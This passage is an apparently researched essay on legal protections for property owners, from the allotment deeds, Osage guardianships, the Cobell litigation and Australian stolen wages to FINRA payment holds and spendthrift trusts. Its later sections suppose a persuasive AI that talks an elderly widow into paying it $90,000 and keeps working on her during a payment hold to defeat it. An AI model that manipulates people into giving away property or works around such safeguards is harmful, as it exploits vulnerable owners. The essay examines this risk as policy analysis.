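McMillen estimates that the government forced about 10,000 of the deeds on their owners. Three Coeur d'Alene landowners, Morris Antelope, Anasta Smo and Philip Wildshoe, refused theirs and would not pay the taxes. They argued that their original papers promised 25 years without tax and that nobody could end this exemption without their consent. The local superintendent, H. D. Lawshe, told them that every Indian in the country could meet in council for a year and still not change the law.

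They were right about the law. In December 1920 the Interior Department's own solicitor agreed with them, and the federal government later sued two Idaho counties over the taxes. It lost in the trial court but won on appeal in 1923, in *United States v. Benewah County*. The appeals court held that full title had never passed to people who had not applied for the deeds and had refused to accept them.

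That ruling helped few others, because most people had not refused their deeds. Charles Burke, who had written the 1906 act and was now commissioner of Indian affairs, decided that accepting a deed had the same effect as applying for one. He also counted mortgaging the land as acceptance, although many owners had borrowed only to pay taxes they should not have owed. One woman on the Pine Ridge reservation had signed for her deed because her neighbours said that anyone who didn't sign would lose their land. Some soldiers received deeds while away fighting in the First World War.

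Under the English presumption of undue influence, a guardian who gains from a ward's signature has to explain the transaction. The Indian Office instead required its wards to produce evidence that they had protested against a deed or had never applied for it. Acts of Congress in 1927 and 1931 allowed the Office to cancel deeds on those terms, but only for land the owner still held. The Office cancelled about 470 deeds, less than 5 percent of those it had forced on people.

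Government lawyers took a more generous view in the 1930s. One argued that paying a tax under threat of losing the land was compulsion, and another that real consent required the "conscious surrender of a known right". By then most of the land was gone. In 1934 the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache tribal council asked the government to survey the losses and repay them. The commissioner replied that this would cost a great deal. According to McMillen, people who lost their land have never received anything.

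Ending the trust, then, cost many owners everything they had. But people whose property stayed under official control were not safe either.

### Guardians for the Osage

When the Osage of Oklahoma divided their land in 1906, they kept the oil and gas beneath it in common, and each enrolled member had a share of the income. An oil boom made those shares extremely valuable. Under the rules Congress (1921) then set, an adult with a certificate of competency received the full share every quarter. An adult without one received $1,000 a quarter if there was enough income, and the Interior Department invested the rest. If that adult had a legal guardian, the income went to the guardian.

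A federal law that predates the 1921 act, discussed in the Oklahoma decision *Wright v. Lamb*, let the state's county courts decide which Osage were incompetent. Local judges therefore chose the guardians, and they picked local white lawyers and businessmen. The 1921 act was written as if some people already had guardians. It does not order courts to appoint one for every Osage of half or more Indian blood, although Osage Culture, a website on the tribe's history, describes it as requiring this.

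In a report quoted in Verified News Network's *Native rights advocates sounded the alarm on dying children*, the investigator Warren Moorehead called conditions among Oklahoma's wards shocking and described many guardians as lost to all decency. He thought there was little incentive to reform the system because judges, bankers and storekeepers also profited from it. A ward who complained to the judge might therefore be complaining to someone who benefited. In 1924 the Indian Rights Association, a reform group, reported that judges were rewarding their supporters with guardianships.

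The killings of the early 1920s mostly exploited a different weakness, which was that an oil share passed to the owner's heirs, who could include a white husband or wife. William Hale, a rich cattleman, had relatives of Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman, murdered so that she would inherit their wealth. That would put it within reach of her husband Ernest, who was Hale's nephew and took part in the plot. Both men received life sentences and were later paroled. In 1925 Congress required the Interior Department's approval for new Osage guardians. It also barred people without Indian ancestry from inheriting from Osage of half or more Indian blood.

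### Money that nobody could count

For land that stayed in trust, the government collected the income and passed it on to the owners. When a rancher rented a parcel for grazing, for example, the Bureau of Indian Affairs approved the lease and collected the rent. The Treasury pooled the money with other owners' money in one account, and another office recorded how much each owner was due and sent out cheques. These records made up the Individual Indian Money accounts. According to the Bureau of Indian Affairs, there were more than 384,000 of these accounts in 2009, and they took in about $298 million, an average of less than $800 each.

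Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued the government in 1996 to make it account for this money. Sentelle (2001), in *Cobell v. Norton*, an appeal decision in her case, wrote that officials could not say how many accounts there should be and lacked adequate records for the balances they reported. In 1998 more than 46,000 accounts had no current address for the owner. The Treasury had also allowed documents to be destroyed after less than seven years.

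Inheritance made the task harder. Suppose a parcel rents for $1,600 a year, its first owner has four children, and each heir also has four. After five generations it has 1,024 owners, each entitled to about $1.56 a year, and a clerk has to know who they all are. The actual average was about 24 shares per parcel, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012) reports a total of more than 1.4 million shares.

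Auditors from the GAO, the Interior Department's own inspector general and the White House budget office had all condemned the management of the accounts over some twenty years, beginning long before the lawsuit. Officials promised improvements each time, but little changed. One consultant estimated that reconciling the accounts would cost more than $200 million and that the results would still be only about 85 percent reliable. A court would probably remove a private trustee with records this poor, but nobody could replace the federal government as trustee.

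In 1999 Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that the government had breached its duties, and the appeal court largely agreed. The parties then spent ten years arguing over how complete the accounting had to be. Lamberth ordered a detailed accounting in 2003. Congress suspended the duty to carry it out after being told that it could cost more than $6 billion, and the appeal court struck down most of his order. He ordered a detailed accounting again in 2005, and the appeal court overruled him again. In 2006 the appeal court took him off the case because his attacks on the Interior Department, which he had called the relic of a racist government, made him appear biased.

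His successor, James Robertson, concluded in 2008 that a proper accounting was impossible with the money Congress would provide. The appeal court rejected this too and told him to get the best accounting the government could afford. The United States was the trustee, so its own legislature was deciding how thoroughly anyone could check its handling of the money.

### Was the debt $455 million or $47 billion?

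In August 2008 Robertson ordered the government to pay $455.6 million. The account holders had asked for about $47 billion, roughly a hundred times as much. They calculated that the government had taken in $3.6 billion over 122 years that it never paid to the owners. They estimated that it had gained the other $43.4 billion by using that money instead of borrowing. JURIST's *Obama administration announces $3.4 billion Indian Trust settlement* (2009) puts the claim higher, at $58 billion. FCNL (2016), a Quaker lobbying group, writes of more than $100 billion in mismanaged royalties, a much broader category than money missing from accounts.

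Much of the disagreement was about who should bear the loss caused by the missing records. The government admitted that 23 percent of the money it received had never reached individual accounts. It said some of this belonged to tribes or other people and had only passed through the system, but it had not worked out how much. Courts often resolve such doubts against a trustee who has failed to keep proper records. Robertson thought applying this rule in full would be unfair to the government, so he used the government's statistical model and chose the estimate in it that most favoured the account holders.

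The missing money may have been closer to his figure. In a 2012 opinion, Judge Judith Rogers noted that an Interior Department accounting had found only minor errors (Bloomberg Law, *Congressionally Approved Settlement Seen As Fair End to Lengthy Indian Trust Dispute*, 2012). But an accounting reveals little about transactions whose records are gone, and it can't show whether officials rented out land too cheaply, which was not part of Cobell's case. Nobody can tell from the record whether there were modest bookkeeping errors or very large losses, mainly because of the trustee's own failures.

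### What the $3.4 billion paid for

The two sides settled in December 2009, and Congress approved the deal a year later. The settlement put $1.4 billion into payments to account holders and $2 billion into buying land. Negotiators later moved $100 million from the land fund to the payments. Everyone in the accounting group received $1,000. A second, overlapping group gave up claims that the government had mismanaged their land and money, in return for at least $500 each and a share of what remained.

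More than half of the headline sum was therefore not compensation. The government used the land fund to buy small inherited shares from willing owners and transfer them to tribes. By the end of the programme in 2022, it had paid $1.69 billion to more than 123,000 people for nearly 3 million acres, according to the Interior Department's *Three Million Acres of Land Returned to Tribes* (2023). The tribes gained from this, but the sellers gave up property in exchange for the money. Divided ownership also remained a problem. The Navajo Nation Washington Office's *Land Buy-Back Program Closes with Considerable Success* (2023) reports that the number of shares available to buy fell only from 2.9 million to 2.4 million.

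Kimberly Craven, one of several account holders who opposed the settlement, asked the Supreme Court to hear her objections (Turtle Talk, *Craven v. Cobell Cert Petition*, 2012). She pointed to the $99 million in lawyers' fees and argued that awards of up to $2 million gave the people who had led the case different interests from everyone else. She also objected to having to supply evidence that the government itself had destroyed. The D.C. Circuit (2012) had already found the settlement fair, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. The settlement became final in November 2012, more than a year after Cobell's death.

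A trial might have produced more than the settlement, but it might also have produced only Robertson's $455.6 million, or nothing. The settlement paid account holders about three times his figure. Many of them were old, and with each further appeal, more of them would have died before being paid.

### Australia's stolen wages

Australian governments controlled Aboriginal workers' pay in a similar way. Under a Queensland law of 1897, officials called protectors, many of them police officers, supervised where Aboriginal people worked. Employers paid much of a worker's wages to the protector, who put the money in a savings account that the worker could not use without permission. The state also took levies from wages for welfare funds. Western Australia and the Northern Territory had their own controls, and many people on cattle stations there worked for little more than food and clothing.

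These controls lasted into the second half of the twentieth century. Some protectors stole from the accounts, and former workers often cannot prove what they earned because so many records are missing. In 2002 Queensland offered them 2,000 or 4,000 Australian dollars each if they gave up their legal claims. Hans Pearson, a former stockman, led a class action covering about 10,000 people. In 2019 the state agreed to pay $190 million to settle it, or roughly $19,000 per person before legal costs.

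Western Australia agreed in 2023 to pay up to $180.4 million, including costs, with $16,500 for each eligible worker. In 2024 the federal government agreed to pay up to $202 million over wages in the Northern Territory. A flat payment means people don't have to prove their wages with documents they never had, but someone who lost twenty years' pay may receive the same amount as someone who lost two.

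### How closely would digital minds resemble these trustees?

If digital minds ever became trustees for most humans, the clearest warning from this history would be about records. Native American landowners could not challenge a balance without documents that only the government held, and no one else could take over as trustee. A digital trustee might keep perfect accounts at almost no cost, which would remove the problem that took up most of the Cobell case. But human owners would still need someone independent of the trustee to judge what their land was worth, because the accounts alone would not show whether the trustee had accepted too little rent.

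In other ways the comparison is weak. The United States had already taken much Native land by force, and many of its voters wanted what was left. Digital minds that obeyed property law would not necessarily want human land. Native Americans were also a small minority, and Congress did not make all of them citizens until 1924. Human owners would begin as the whole electorate, so they would have far more power to refuse a trusteeship or set its terms.

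The late and partial redress in both countries also relied on governments obeying courts that ruled against them, and on some officials changing their minds. Lawshe, who had told Morris Antelope that no council could alter the law, wrote less than a year later that freeing all Indians from government control would go down in history as a betrayal. By then he had argued with several owners who stood to lose their land over unpaid taxes. A digital trustee might never change its mind in this way, and its wards would then depend entirely on whether it still obeyed human courts.

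## Can banks and reporting duties stop a transfer in time?

Most savings pass through a bank or broker when they are transferred, so their staff are often the only outsiders who can stop a payment before the money is gone. American law gives them several powers to do this but imposes few duties. These powers don't protect a house, because an owner can sign a deed without telling her bank.

### Eleven weeks at most

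The widow, who is eighty, has $400,000 with a stockbroker. One Monday she phones to sell some shares and wire $90,000 to her neighbour. She has never withdrawn more than $3,000 at once, and the broker can hear a man telling her what to say.

The broker's firm must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body supervised by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11* explains that Rule 4512 requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, someone they can call if they are worried about a customer. The widow named her niece. The niece has no authority over the account, but she can tell the firm whether her aunt has been ill and what she knows about the neighbour. Customers don't have to name anyone. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Proposes Increased Protections for Senior Investors and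 Other Vulnerable Customers* reports that FINRA wants to let firms use the term "emergency contact" instead of "trusted contact", in the hope that more customers will name one.

The firm can also temporarily hold the payment under FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, which covers customers aged 65 and over, and younger adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The firm must reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the customer, which includes using undue influence to get control of her money. It can hold the sale of the shares as well as the payment. A supervisor or a member of the legal or compliance staff must authorise the hold, and the firm must start an internal review immediately. Within two business days it must tell the widow and her niece about the hold, though it can leave out anyone it suspects.

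The hold lasts up to 15 business days. If the review supports the suspicion, the firm can add 10 business days, and if it has also notified a state agency or a court, it can add another 30. The maximum is therefore 55 business days, or eleven weeks. If the widow still wants to pay her neighbour by then, and no agency or court has extended the hold, the firm can no longer stop her under the rule.

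The firm could also have sent the money on Monday, because holds are optional. Rule 2165 only protects a firm that places a hold from being found in violation of certain other FINRA rules.

In *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), FINRA asked for comments on changes to both rules, including extending the maximum hold to 145 business days, or 29 weeks, to allow for slow state investigations. On 13 August 2026 it sent the SEC a proposal that would allow longer holds in limited circumstances. The proposal would also create Rule 2166, which would let a firm that reasonably suspects fraud delay a payment by a customer of any age for up to 10 business days. The SEC generally has up to 240 days after publishing a proposal to decide on it, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Policy Agenda* (2026), so it may not decide until spring 2027.

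### Reports do not stop payments

Financial institutions must send a suspicious activity report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) if a suspicious transaction involves at least $5,000. They usually have 30 days to file, and the report doesn't stop the payment. Carlin, Umar and Yi note in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (2022) that reporting alone did little to limit losses, because the money was often hard to recover by the time anyone investigated.

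Many states also have "report and hold" laws based on a model act that state securities regulators approved in 2016. A firm that delays a payment under the model act must send the results of its review to the state securities regulator and adult protective services. A social worker can then visit the widow, but generally cannot make her accept help if she is competent. The federal Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects financial institutions and their trained staff from liability for reporting suspected exploitation, but does not give them the power to stop a payment.

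FINRA's rules don't apply to ordinary bank accounts, so a bank's power to hold a payment depends mostly on state law. About half of the states had given banks that power by March 2025, according to a count cited in Moore & Van Allen's *Newly Enacted North Carolina Law Seeks to Encourage Proactive Efforts*, and North Carolina has since joined them. The permitted delays vary, and one state law described in CUNA Strategic Services' *What Credit Unions Need to Know About New Elder Financial Exploitation Laws* allows 5 to 30 business days. Federal and state regulators issued a joint statement to banks in December 2024, but it created no new standards (Krebs, Hartman and Stabile, 2025, *2 Practical Ways For Banks To Battle Elder Financial Abuse*).

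### Do holds and training reduce losses?

Carlin and colleagues tested whether it helps to give financial professionals these powers without requiring them to act. By the end of 2020, thirty states had let brokers or advisers call a trusted contact and delay payments. Because the states changed their laws at different times, the researchers could compare places before and after a change with places where the law had not changed. They used monthly suspicious activity reports from 3,139 counties between 2014 and 2020.

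Reports of elder financial exploitation fell by 0.186 per county per month, or about 14 percent of the average. The decline grew from 9 percent of the average after one year to 23 percent after two. But fewer reports don't necessarily mean less exploitation, because the firm has nothing to report if a call to the niece clears up a suspicion.

To deal with this problem, the researchers also used local police records to compare financial crimes against people over 65 with those against people aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. Relative to the younger group, crimes against older people fell by about 4 percent after one year and 7 percent after two, and the effect was larger for losses above $700. These smaller figures probably better reflect what the laws achieved, although police never hear about most exploitation.

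Reports from banks, which mostly concern relatives and carers, fell, but reports from money transfer businesses, which mostly concern overseas scams, did not. A nephew may give up if he learns that the firm can phone his sister, but a criminal abroad has little reason to care. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that staff settle nine out of ten cases by calling a trusted contact and use holds as a last resort.

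All of this depends on staff noticing a problem and acting on it. Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy (2019), in *Safeguarding Older People From Financial Abuse*, surveyed 898 employees of Irish banks and found that two thirds had at some point suspected that a customer was being financially abused.

AARP designed an online course, BankSafe, to teach staff to stop exploitation before money leaves an account. It tested the course with Virginia Tech in 2018 on 1,816 employees of 82 banks and credit unions. Over six months, trained employees stopped $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts ($865 per employee), while untrained employees stopped $54,384 ($70 per employee), according to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019).

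The twelvefold gap probably overstates the effect of the training. AARP was testing its own course, and the director of BankSafe co-wrote the report. AARP's announcement doesn't say that staff were assigned to the course at random, so the trained group may have been keener or worked in busier branches. Trained staff also reported four times as many suspected incidents, and some of that difference could come from better record-keeping. A few large payments could account for much of the $900,915. But a short online course is cheap, and it could be worth giving even if the true effect were a quarter as large.

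### After the money has left

If nobody stops the payment, the bank that receives it may still be able to freeze the money. An FBI team contacts receiving banks and asks them to do this. In 2025 the team handled 642 cases with victims aged 60 and over and froze $32.9 million of the $65.4 million they had lost, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). For all victims, including businesses, it froze 58 percent.

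Freezing half the money is a good result for the cases that reach the team, but very few do. Older people reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime that year, and the team froze about 0.4 percent of that. The 642 cases averaged more than $100,000 each and were presumably those where a freeze seemed possible. Frozen money may not all go back to one victim, since several people may have paid into the same account.

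A quick report can save all the money. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers. Their real lawyers tried the receiving bank without success, but when the FBI contacted the bank, it still held the full amount.

This method works poorly for cryptocurrency, because no bank holds the money at the other end. Older people lost $4.35 billion in 2025 in complaints involving cryptocurrency, more than half of their total losses, according to FBI figures reported by HousingWire. Often the only payment a bank can stop is the first one, which goes from the victim's bank account to her own account at a legitimate cryptocurrency exchange and looks like an ordinary investment.

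### Who pays in Britain and Australia?

American law rarely requires a bank to repay a customer who authorised a payment, even if a criminal tricked her into it. But regulators can punish a firm that ignores fraud. In 2025, Walmart paid $10 million to settle FTC allegations that it had kept processing scam victims' money transfers without properly training its staff or warning customers.

Since October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to reimburse consumers who were tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. Firms can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, so the scammer's bank has a reason to look closely at who opens accounts with it.

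British banks have much less time to investigate than American brokers. A transfer ordinarily has to arrive by the end of the next business day. Since late 2024, a bank has been able to delay a transfer by up to 72 more hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. That is enough time to phone the customer, but not for a social worker to investigate.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, is meant to cover telephone companies and digital platforms as well as banks. It requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and fines can exceed A$50 million. Victims have no automatic right to reimbursement, but can seek compensation from companies that failed in their duties. This is harder for victims than the British system, because they have to establish what several large companies should have done. But the framework also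 puts pressure on the platform that carried the scammer's advertisement, which the British reimbursement rule does not.

Making banks pay for fraud gives them reason to stop it, but also to block payments that are probably legitimate. American brokers have weaker reasons to do either.

### Coached customers and false alarms

Suppose the neighbour has rehearsed the call with the widow. The widow tells the firm that the $90,000 is for a new roof, that her niece only wants to inherit, and that she will move her account if the firm keeps asking. The firm can still hold the payment if its suspicion is reasonable, but her answers make the hold harder to justify.

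Coached victims can still listen to an outsider who knows the scheme. In 2025 FBI agents warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, including a woman who was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. The agents could explain exactly how the fraud worked, which few bank tellers can do. The FBI estimates that these warnings saved $226 million, though that figure depends on guesses about how much more the victims would have paid.

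The trusted contact may be the person taking the money. Carlin and colleagues cite a random sample of 1,051 reports of elder exploitation from the CFPB, of which 36 percent involved a family member. Rule 2165 lets a firm skip notifying a contact it suspects. If the firm doesn't suspect him, he learns from its call that someone has noticed, and he can coach the customer before the firm next speaks to her.

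Firms also hold legitimate payments. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 large payments by older customers, of which 500 are exploitative. Its staff and software flag 80 percent of the exploitative payments and only 2 percent of the others. The bank then stops 400 exploitative payments and 1,990 legitimate ones, so about five in six of the payments it holds are legitimate.

Most of those people would only have to answer a phone call. Some would lose the house they were trying to buy, and others would have to explain to a stranger why they want to help a grandson. Chris Iacovella, who heads a trade association for securities firms, objected to FINRA's plans on these grounds in March 2026. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* quotes him warning against "months-long freezes" for customers who have done nothing wrong.

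There is little evidence on how often this happens. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary of the published version of Carlin and colleagues' study, reports that customer complaints against advisers did not rise after states allowed holds. That is mildly reassuring, but many people annoyed by a delay would just complain to the adviser or move their money.

### Would a delay weaken a very persuasive AI?

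Now suppose the widow wants to pay the $90,000 to a digital mind that has persuaded her to support its work. A hold might help because persuasion fades. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, it faded by about 85 percent over five to ten months.

For a rough calculation, suppose that this took seven and a half months and that the effect shrank at the same proportional rate each week. The different holds would then remove these shares of it:

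| Hold | Share of the effect that fades |
|---|---|
| 72 hours (Britain's extra time) | 2 percent |
| 10 business days (proposed Rule 2166) | 11 percent |
| 55 business days (current Rule 2165) | 47 percent |
| 145 business days (January 2026 proposal) | 82 percent |

In a hypothetical example, the widow's willingness to pay is scored from 0 to 100, and she pays if it is above 50. It starts at 30, and the AI raises it to 60. After a ten-day hold it is about 57 and she still pays, but after eleven weeks it is about 46 and she does not. If the AI had raised it to 90, it would still be above 60 after eleven weeks, and she would pay.

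These numbers come from opinions about government policy, and a wish to give money away may fade faster or more slowly. Memories often fade fastest at the start, and if persuasion does too, short holds would do more than the table suggests. Still, the calculation suggests that a delay of a few days works mainly by giving other people a chance to talk to her, and that a hold would have to last months for persuasion to fade much by itself.

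The calculation also assumes that the AI leaves her alone during the hold, which Rule 2165 does not require. It could talk to her every day, and one persuasive conversation in the final week might restore everything that had faded. It could even use the delay as an argument, telling her truthfully that the broker earns fees on money that stays in her account. A court might order the AI to stop contacting her, but someone would first have to convince a judge that it had done something wrong.

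A firm would also need grounds for the hold. If the AI has told the widow only the truth, the firm could still suspect undue influence, which counts under Rule 2165. For a healthy shareholder of 45, that rule doesn't apply at all, and the proposed Rule 2166 requires a suspicion of fraud. Britain's extra 72 hours also depends on suspected fraud or dishonesty, and Australia's framework defines a scam by its deception. A candid AI that persuaded the shareholder to give away her savings would therefore fall outside all of them. (A cooling-off period that applied to every large gift would not have this gap.)

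### AI on the owner's side

Banks already use software to look for suspicious payments, but they rarely publish how many legitimate payments it stops, and vendors' claims about their own software are poor evidence. The two experiments described earlier are better evidence. In them, AI advisers and a browser tool did well at flagging scams, but neither experiment involved a bank deciding whether to hold a customer's money.

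Software might help most by reducing false alarms. In the example of 100,000 payments, if the bank stopped 0.2 percent of good payments instead of 2 percent, false alarms would fall from 1,990 to 199. Two thirds of the held payments would then be exploitative, and staff would have time to talk to each customer properly. But a bank can train such software only on cases that somebody has labelled as exploitation, and these will seldom include gifts that followed honest persuasion.

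A bank's system also has data only on the payment. An AI that worked for the widow could read her conversations with the persuader, point out what the persuader had left out, and ask her a week later whether she still wanted to give the money. This AI would have to be at least roughly as capable as the persuader and independent of it. If the persuader had been her financial adviser for ten years, though, she might well ask it which AI to use.

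## Can owners bind themselves in advance against giving property away?

A restraint on alienation limits an owner's power to sell, give away or pledge property. American courts rarely let an owner impose one on herself, and most restraints that work come from somebody else, such as a legislature or a relative who writes a will. A restraint can last a lifetime and doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a problem, whereas a bank can delay a payment only if its staff suspect something, and for weeks at most.

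### Why courts dislike restraints

Suppose the widow's father had left her the house on condition that she never sell it. A court would probably ignore the condition. Gray, in *Restraints on the Alienation of Property*, wrote in the nineteenth century that such a condition on full ownership of land is generally void, and that nobody disputed this any more. The English judge Edward Coke had called it absurd for someone with no chance of getting land back to forbid its new owner to sell it. Hirsch (1995), in *Spendthrift Trusts and Public Policy*, gives an economic reason: land that nobody can sell cannot pass to the person who would use it best.

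Courts accept some narrower restraints, such as a relative's right to match any outside offer. Greenleaf Trust's *Restraints on Alienation* (2026) lists factors that favor upholding a restraint, including a price that isn't fixed in advance, a small number of people affected and a legitimate purpose, though it adds that "legitimate" is about as vague as "reasonable".

*The Minority Doctrine Concerning Direct Restraints on Alienation* distinguishes three forms of restraint, each with a different result when the owner breaks it. If the widow gives her house to the neighbour despite a disabling restraint, the gift has no effect and she keeps the house. Under a forfeiture restraint, she loses the house to whoever is next in line. If she has only promised not to transfer it, the neighbour may keep the house and she may owe damages. Only the disabling restraint leaves her position unchanged, and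 it is also the form courts have resisted most.

### Trusts that somebody else sets up

The main exception is the spendthrift trust. Its beneficiary cannot assign future payments, and her creditors generally cannot seize those payments before the trustee makes them.

The trust in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Nichols v. Eaton* (1875) used forfeiture. Sarah Eaton left her estate to three trustees, who were to pay the income to her children. If a son went bankrupt or tried to sell his income, he lost his right to it, though the trustees could still choose to pay him. Her son Amasa went bankrupt in 1868, and the man collecting for his creditors claimed the income. The claim failed because Amasa no longer had an enforceable right to it.

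That was enough to decide the case, but Justice Miller went further. He saw no reason why a parent should not protect a child from "his own improvidence, or incapacity for self-protection". The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that nobody had misled creditors, because they could read the will in the public records. Hirsch points out that Miller relied on cases from Pennsylvania, where creditors were unusually weak because the state had no separate court of equity.

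Seven years later, in *Broadway National Bank v. Adams* (1882), a Massachusetts court enforced a disabling restraint. Charles Adams's brother had left $75,000 in trust and ordered the trustees to pay Charles the income twice a year, free from his creditors and from any advance assignment. Morton answered Coke's objection by separating the fund from the income. The restraint took no property off the market, because the trustee could sell the investments at any time and Charles could do what he liked with each payment once he had it.

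In the preface to his second edition, part of which Blackwell's reprints, the Harvard law professor John Chipman Gray accused the Supreme Court of weakening the duty to keep promises and pay debts. He feared a privileged class that could speculate and cheat and still live in luxury. His view did not prevail in the United States, where every jurisdiction now has a statute permitting spendthrift trusts, according to a casebook from CALI, a legal education non-profit. Hirsch reports that disabling restraints remained void in Britain, though trusts there can still use forfeiture.

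Gray was right that the trusts protect people who have done wrong. Morris Nichols' *Mennen v. Fiduciary Trust Int'l of Del* (2017) describes a Delaware ruling that barred people with claims over a beneficiary's breaches of fiduciary duty from reaching his trust. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted, makes no exception for people the beneficiary has injured. The Colorado Bar Association's *Creditor's Claims; Spendthrift and Discretionary Trusts* reproduces the Code's exceptions, which cover court-ordered support for a child, spouse or former spouse, payment for services that protected the beneficiary's interest, and some government claims.

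The code also requires a spendthrift clause to block both voluntary transfers and creditors. Hirsch explains that stopping the widow from giving her income away would achieve little if her creditors could still collect, even though letting them collect might seem fairer. She could borrow against the income, default, and let the lender take it, so a persuader who could not receive a gift could become her creditor instead.

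### Signing away next year's income

Suppose the widow's brother left money in a trust with a spendthrift clause, and the trust pays her $20,000 every June and December for life. In January the neighbour persuades her to sign over all of next year's income, and he sends the signed paper to the trustee.

The trustee can ignore the paper and keep paying the widow, in which case the neighbour gets nothing and cannot sue the trustee. But the code's official comment also lets the trustee treat the paper as her instruction to pay the neighbour. If the trustee pays the neighbour $20,000 in June and the widow changes her mind in August, she can stop the December payment but cannot withdraw her instruction for the June one.

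If the neighbour paid the widow $10,000 for her trust income, he may have a claim against savings she kept outside the trust. Hirsch notes that courts refuse to enforce such a sale against the trust, but many let the buyer recover damages from the beneficiary's general assets.

The passage of time does not strengthen the neighbour's position, although it would if this were an ordinary gift obtained by undue influence. In *Haymond v. Haymond*, a 2024 West Virginia case, two beneficiaries challenged a transfer of their interests to one of their trustees twenty years after making it. Greenleaf Trust's *Spendthrift Clauses* (2024) reports that the state's highest court held such transfers void from the start, not voidable, so the time limit that would have defeated the claim did not apply.

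The widow can still hand over each payment after it reaches her bank account. If she lives ten more years, the neighbour can still get everything, but he needs twenty separate gifts instead of the one signature he would have needed without the clause. This helps if his persuasion fades between payments and he does not renew it.

The clause has gaps too. According to the Colorado Bar Association's text, it does not prevent a beneficiary from refusing an inheritance before accepting it, or from using a power to choose who receives trust property. If the brother's will lets the widow choose anyone to receive the fund after her death, the neighbour could ask her to choose him.

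### Why a trust for oneself is weaker

Adelaide Windram tried to give herself the protection that Charles Adams had received from his brother. In 1879 she put her own property in a trust that paid her the income and barred her from assigning it in advance. She and her husband then borrowed a large sum from a bank, and she assigned the income as security. Morton, in *Pacific National Bank v. Windram* (1882), held that the ban was invalid and that the bank could take the income.

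Morton's main reason was fairness to creditors. Charles Adams's creditors had no claim on his brother's money, but Windram was trying to enjoy her own money while keeping it from people she owed. Windram's side also argued that a married woman needed protection from her husband's "persuasion and undue influence". English courts had accepted that argument for decades and enforced such bans for married women but for no one else. Morton replied that the special protection had gone because Massachusetts now gave wives the same power over property as single women. He added that a wife who wanted a trustee could ask the court to appoint one.

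Windram lost her protection because the law had come to regard her as a capable adult. The same reasoning would deny protection to a healthy shareholder today who wanted it against a far more capable persuader.

Under the Uniform Trust Code, a creditor or assignee of the person who set up a trust can reach the largest amount that the trustee could pay that person. If the widow puts $600,000 in trust and the trustee may pay her any of it, an assignee such as the neighbour can reach all of it. If the trustee may pay her only the income and the rest must go to her niece, the principal is normally safe from the neighbour, because the widow has already given it away.

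Nearly all these rules developed in disputes with creditors. An older treatise, excerpted in Chest of Books' *The homestead exemption Part 13*, reports finding no decision on whether an owner could block only her own voluntary transfers. An owner who wants protection only from her own generosity is therefore subject to a rule that judges designed for people trying to avoid their debts.

About twenty states have passed asset-protection statutes that relax the rule, beginning with Alaska and Delaware in 1997. The owner must usually make the trust irrevocable and appoint a trustee in the state. Existing creditors have a limited period, often two to four years, to challenge the transfer. After that, neither creditors nor assignees can take her interest, even if she remains a beneficiary. But the trustee can still pay her money that she then gives away, and many of these statutes let her keep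 the power to replace the trustee. Courts in other states may also refuse to apply the statute.

### Homes, pensions and cooling-off periods

The widow's most valuable asset is probably her house. The constitutions of Texas and Florida protect an owner's home, or homestead, from most creditors, whatever its value, but they limit the acreage. Texas protects up to 10 acres in a town and 200 acres for a family in the country, while Florida protects up to half an acre in a municipality and 160 acres elsewhere. In either state, a hospital with an unpaid bill of $300,000 cannot force the sale of a $600,000 home. A lender who financed the purchase, a tax authority, or a builder with a valid claim for work on the house can force a sale.

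Both states also require a husband or wife to join in a sale or mortgage of the home, even if the other spouse is the sole owner. The owner's spouse can therefore block the neighbour's plan. That protection ends when the spouse dies, which is often when the survivor is loneliest and easiest to persuade. The homestead laws protect the home from the owner's creditors but don't stop the owner from giving it away. Florida's constitution expressly allows the owner to transfer a homestead by "mortgage, sale or gift", and a Texas widow can sign a deed just as freely.

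American pensions have a stricter rule. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires most private employers' pension plans to bar members from assigning their benefits to anyone else. In 1990 the Supreme Court applied the ban even to a union official who had embezzled from his union, so the union could not take his pension. A divorce court can still divide a pension, and a retired member can direct up to 10 percent of each payment to someone else as long as she remains free to cancel. The larger weakness is that many plans let a member take her savings as a lump sum or move them to an individual retirement account, which this part of ERISA does not cover.

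Cooling-off rights let a person cancel a deal shortly after signing. The FTC gives Americans three business days to cancel many door-to-door purchases, and federal law gives them the same time to cancel many loans secured on their homes, though not the loan used to buy the home. These rights mostly protect buyers and borrowers. A few laws protect sellers, such as a California statute that gives some owners facing foreclosure five business days to cancel the sale of their home, but none of these rights covers an ordinary gift.

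### Land and shares held by a group

New Zealand restricts transfers of Māori freehold land, most of which has many co-owners. Under Te Ture Whenua Māori Act 1993, an owner can transfer her share only to certain people connected with the land, such as her children, other relatives or fellow owners from the same kin group. Owners with at least 75 percent of the shares must agree to sell or give away a whole block that has no trustees. People connected with the land have the first right to buy it, and the Māori Land Court must confirm the transfer. The court also considers whether the price is adequate, which gives owners some protection against better-informed buyers.

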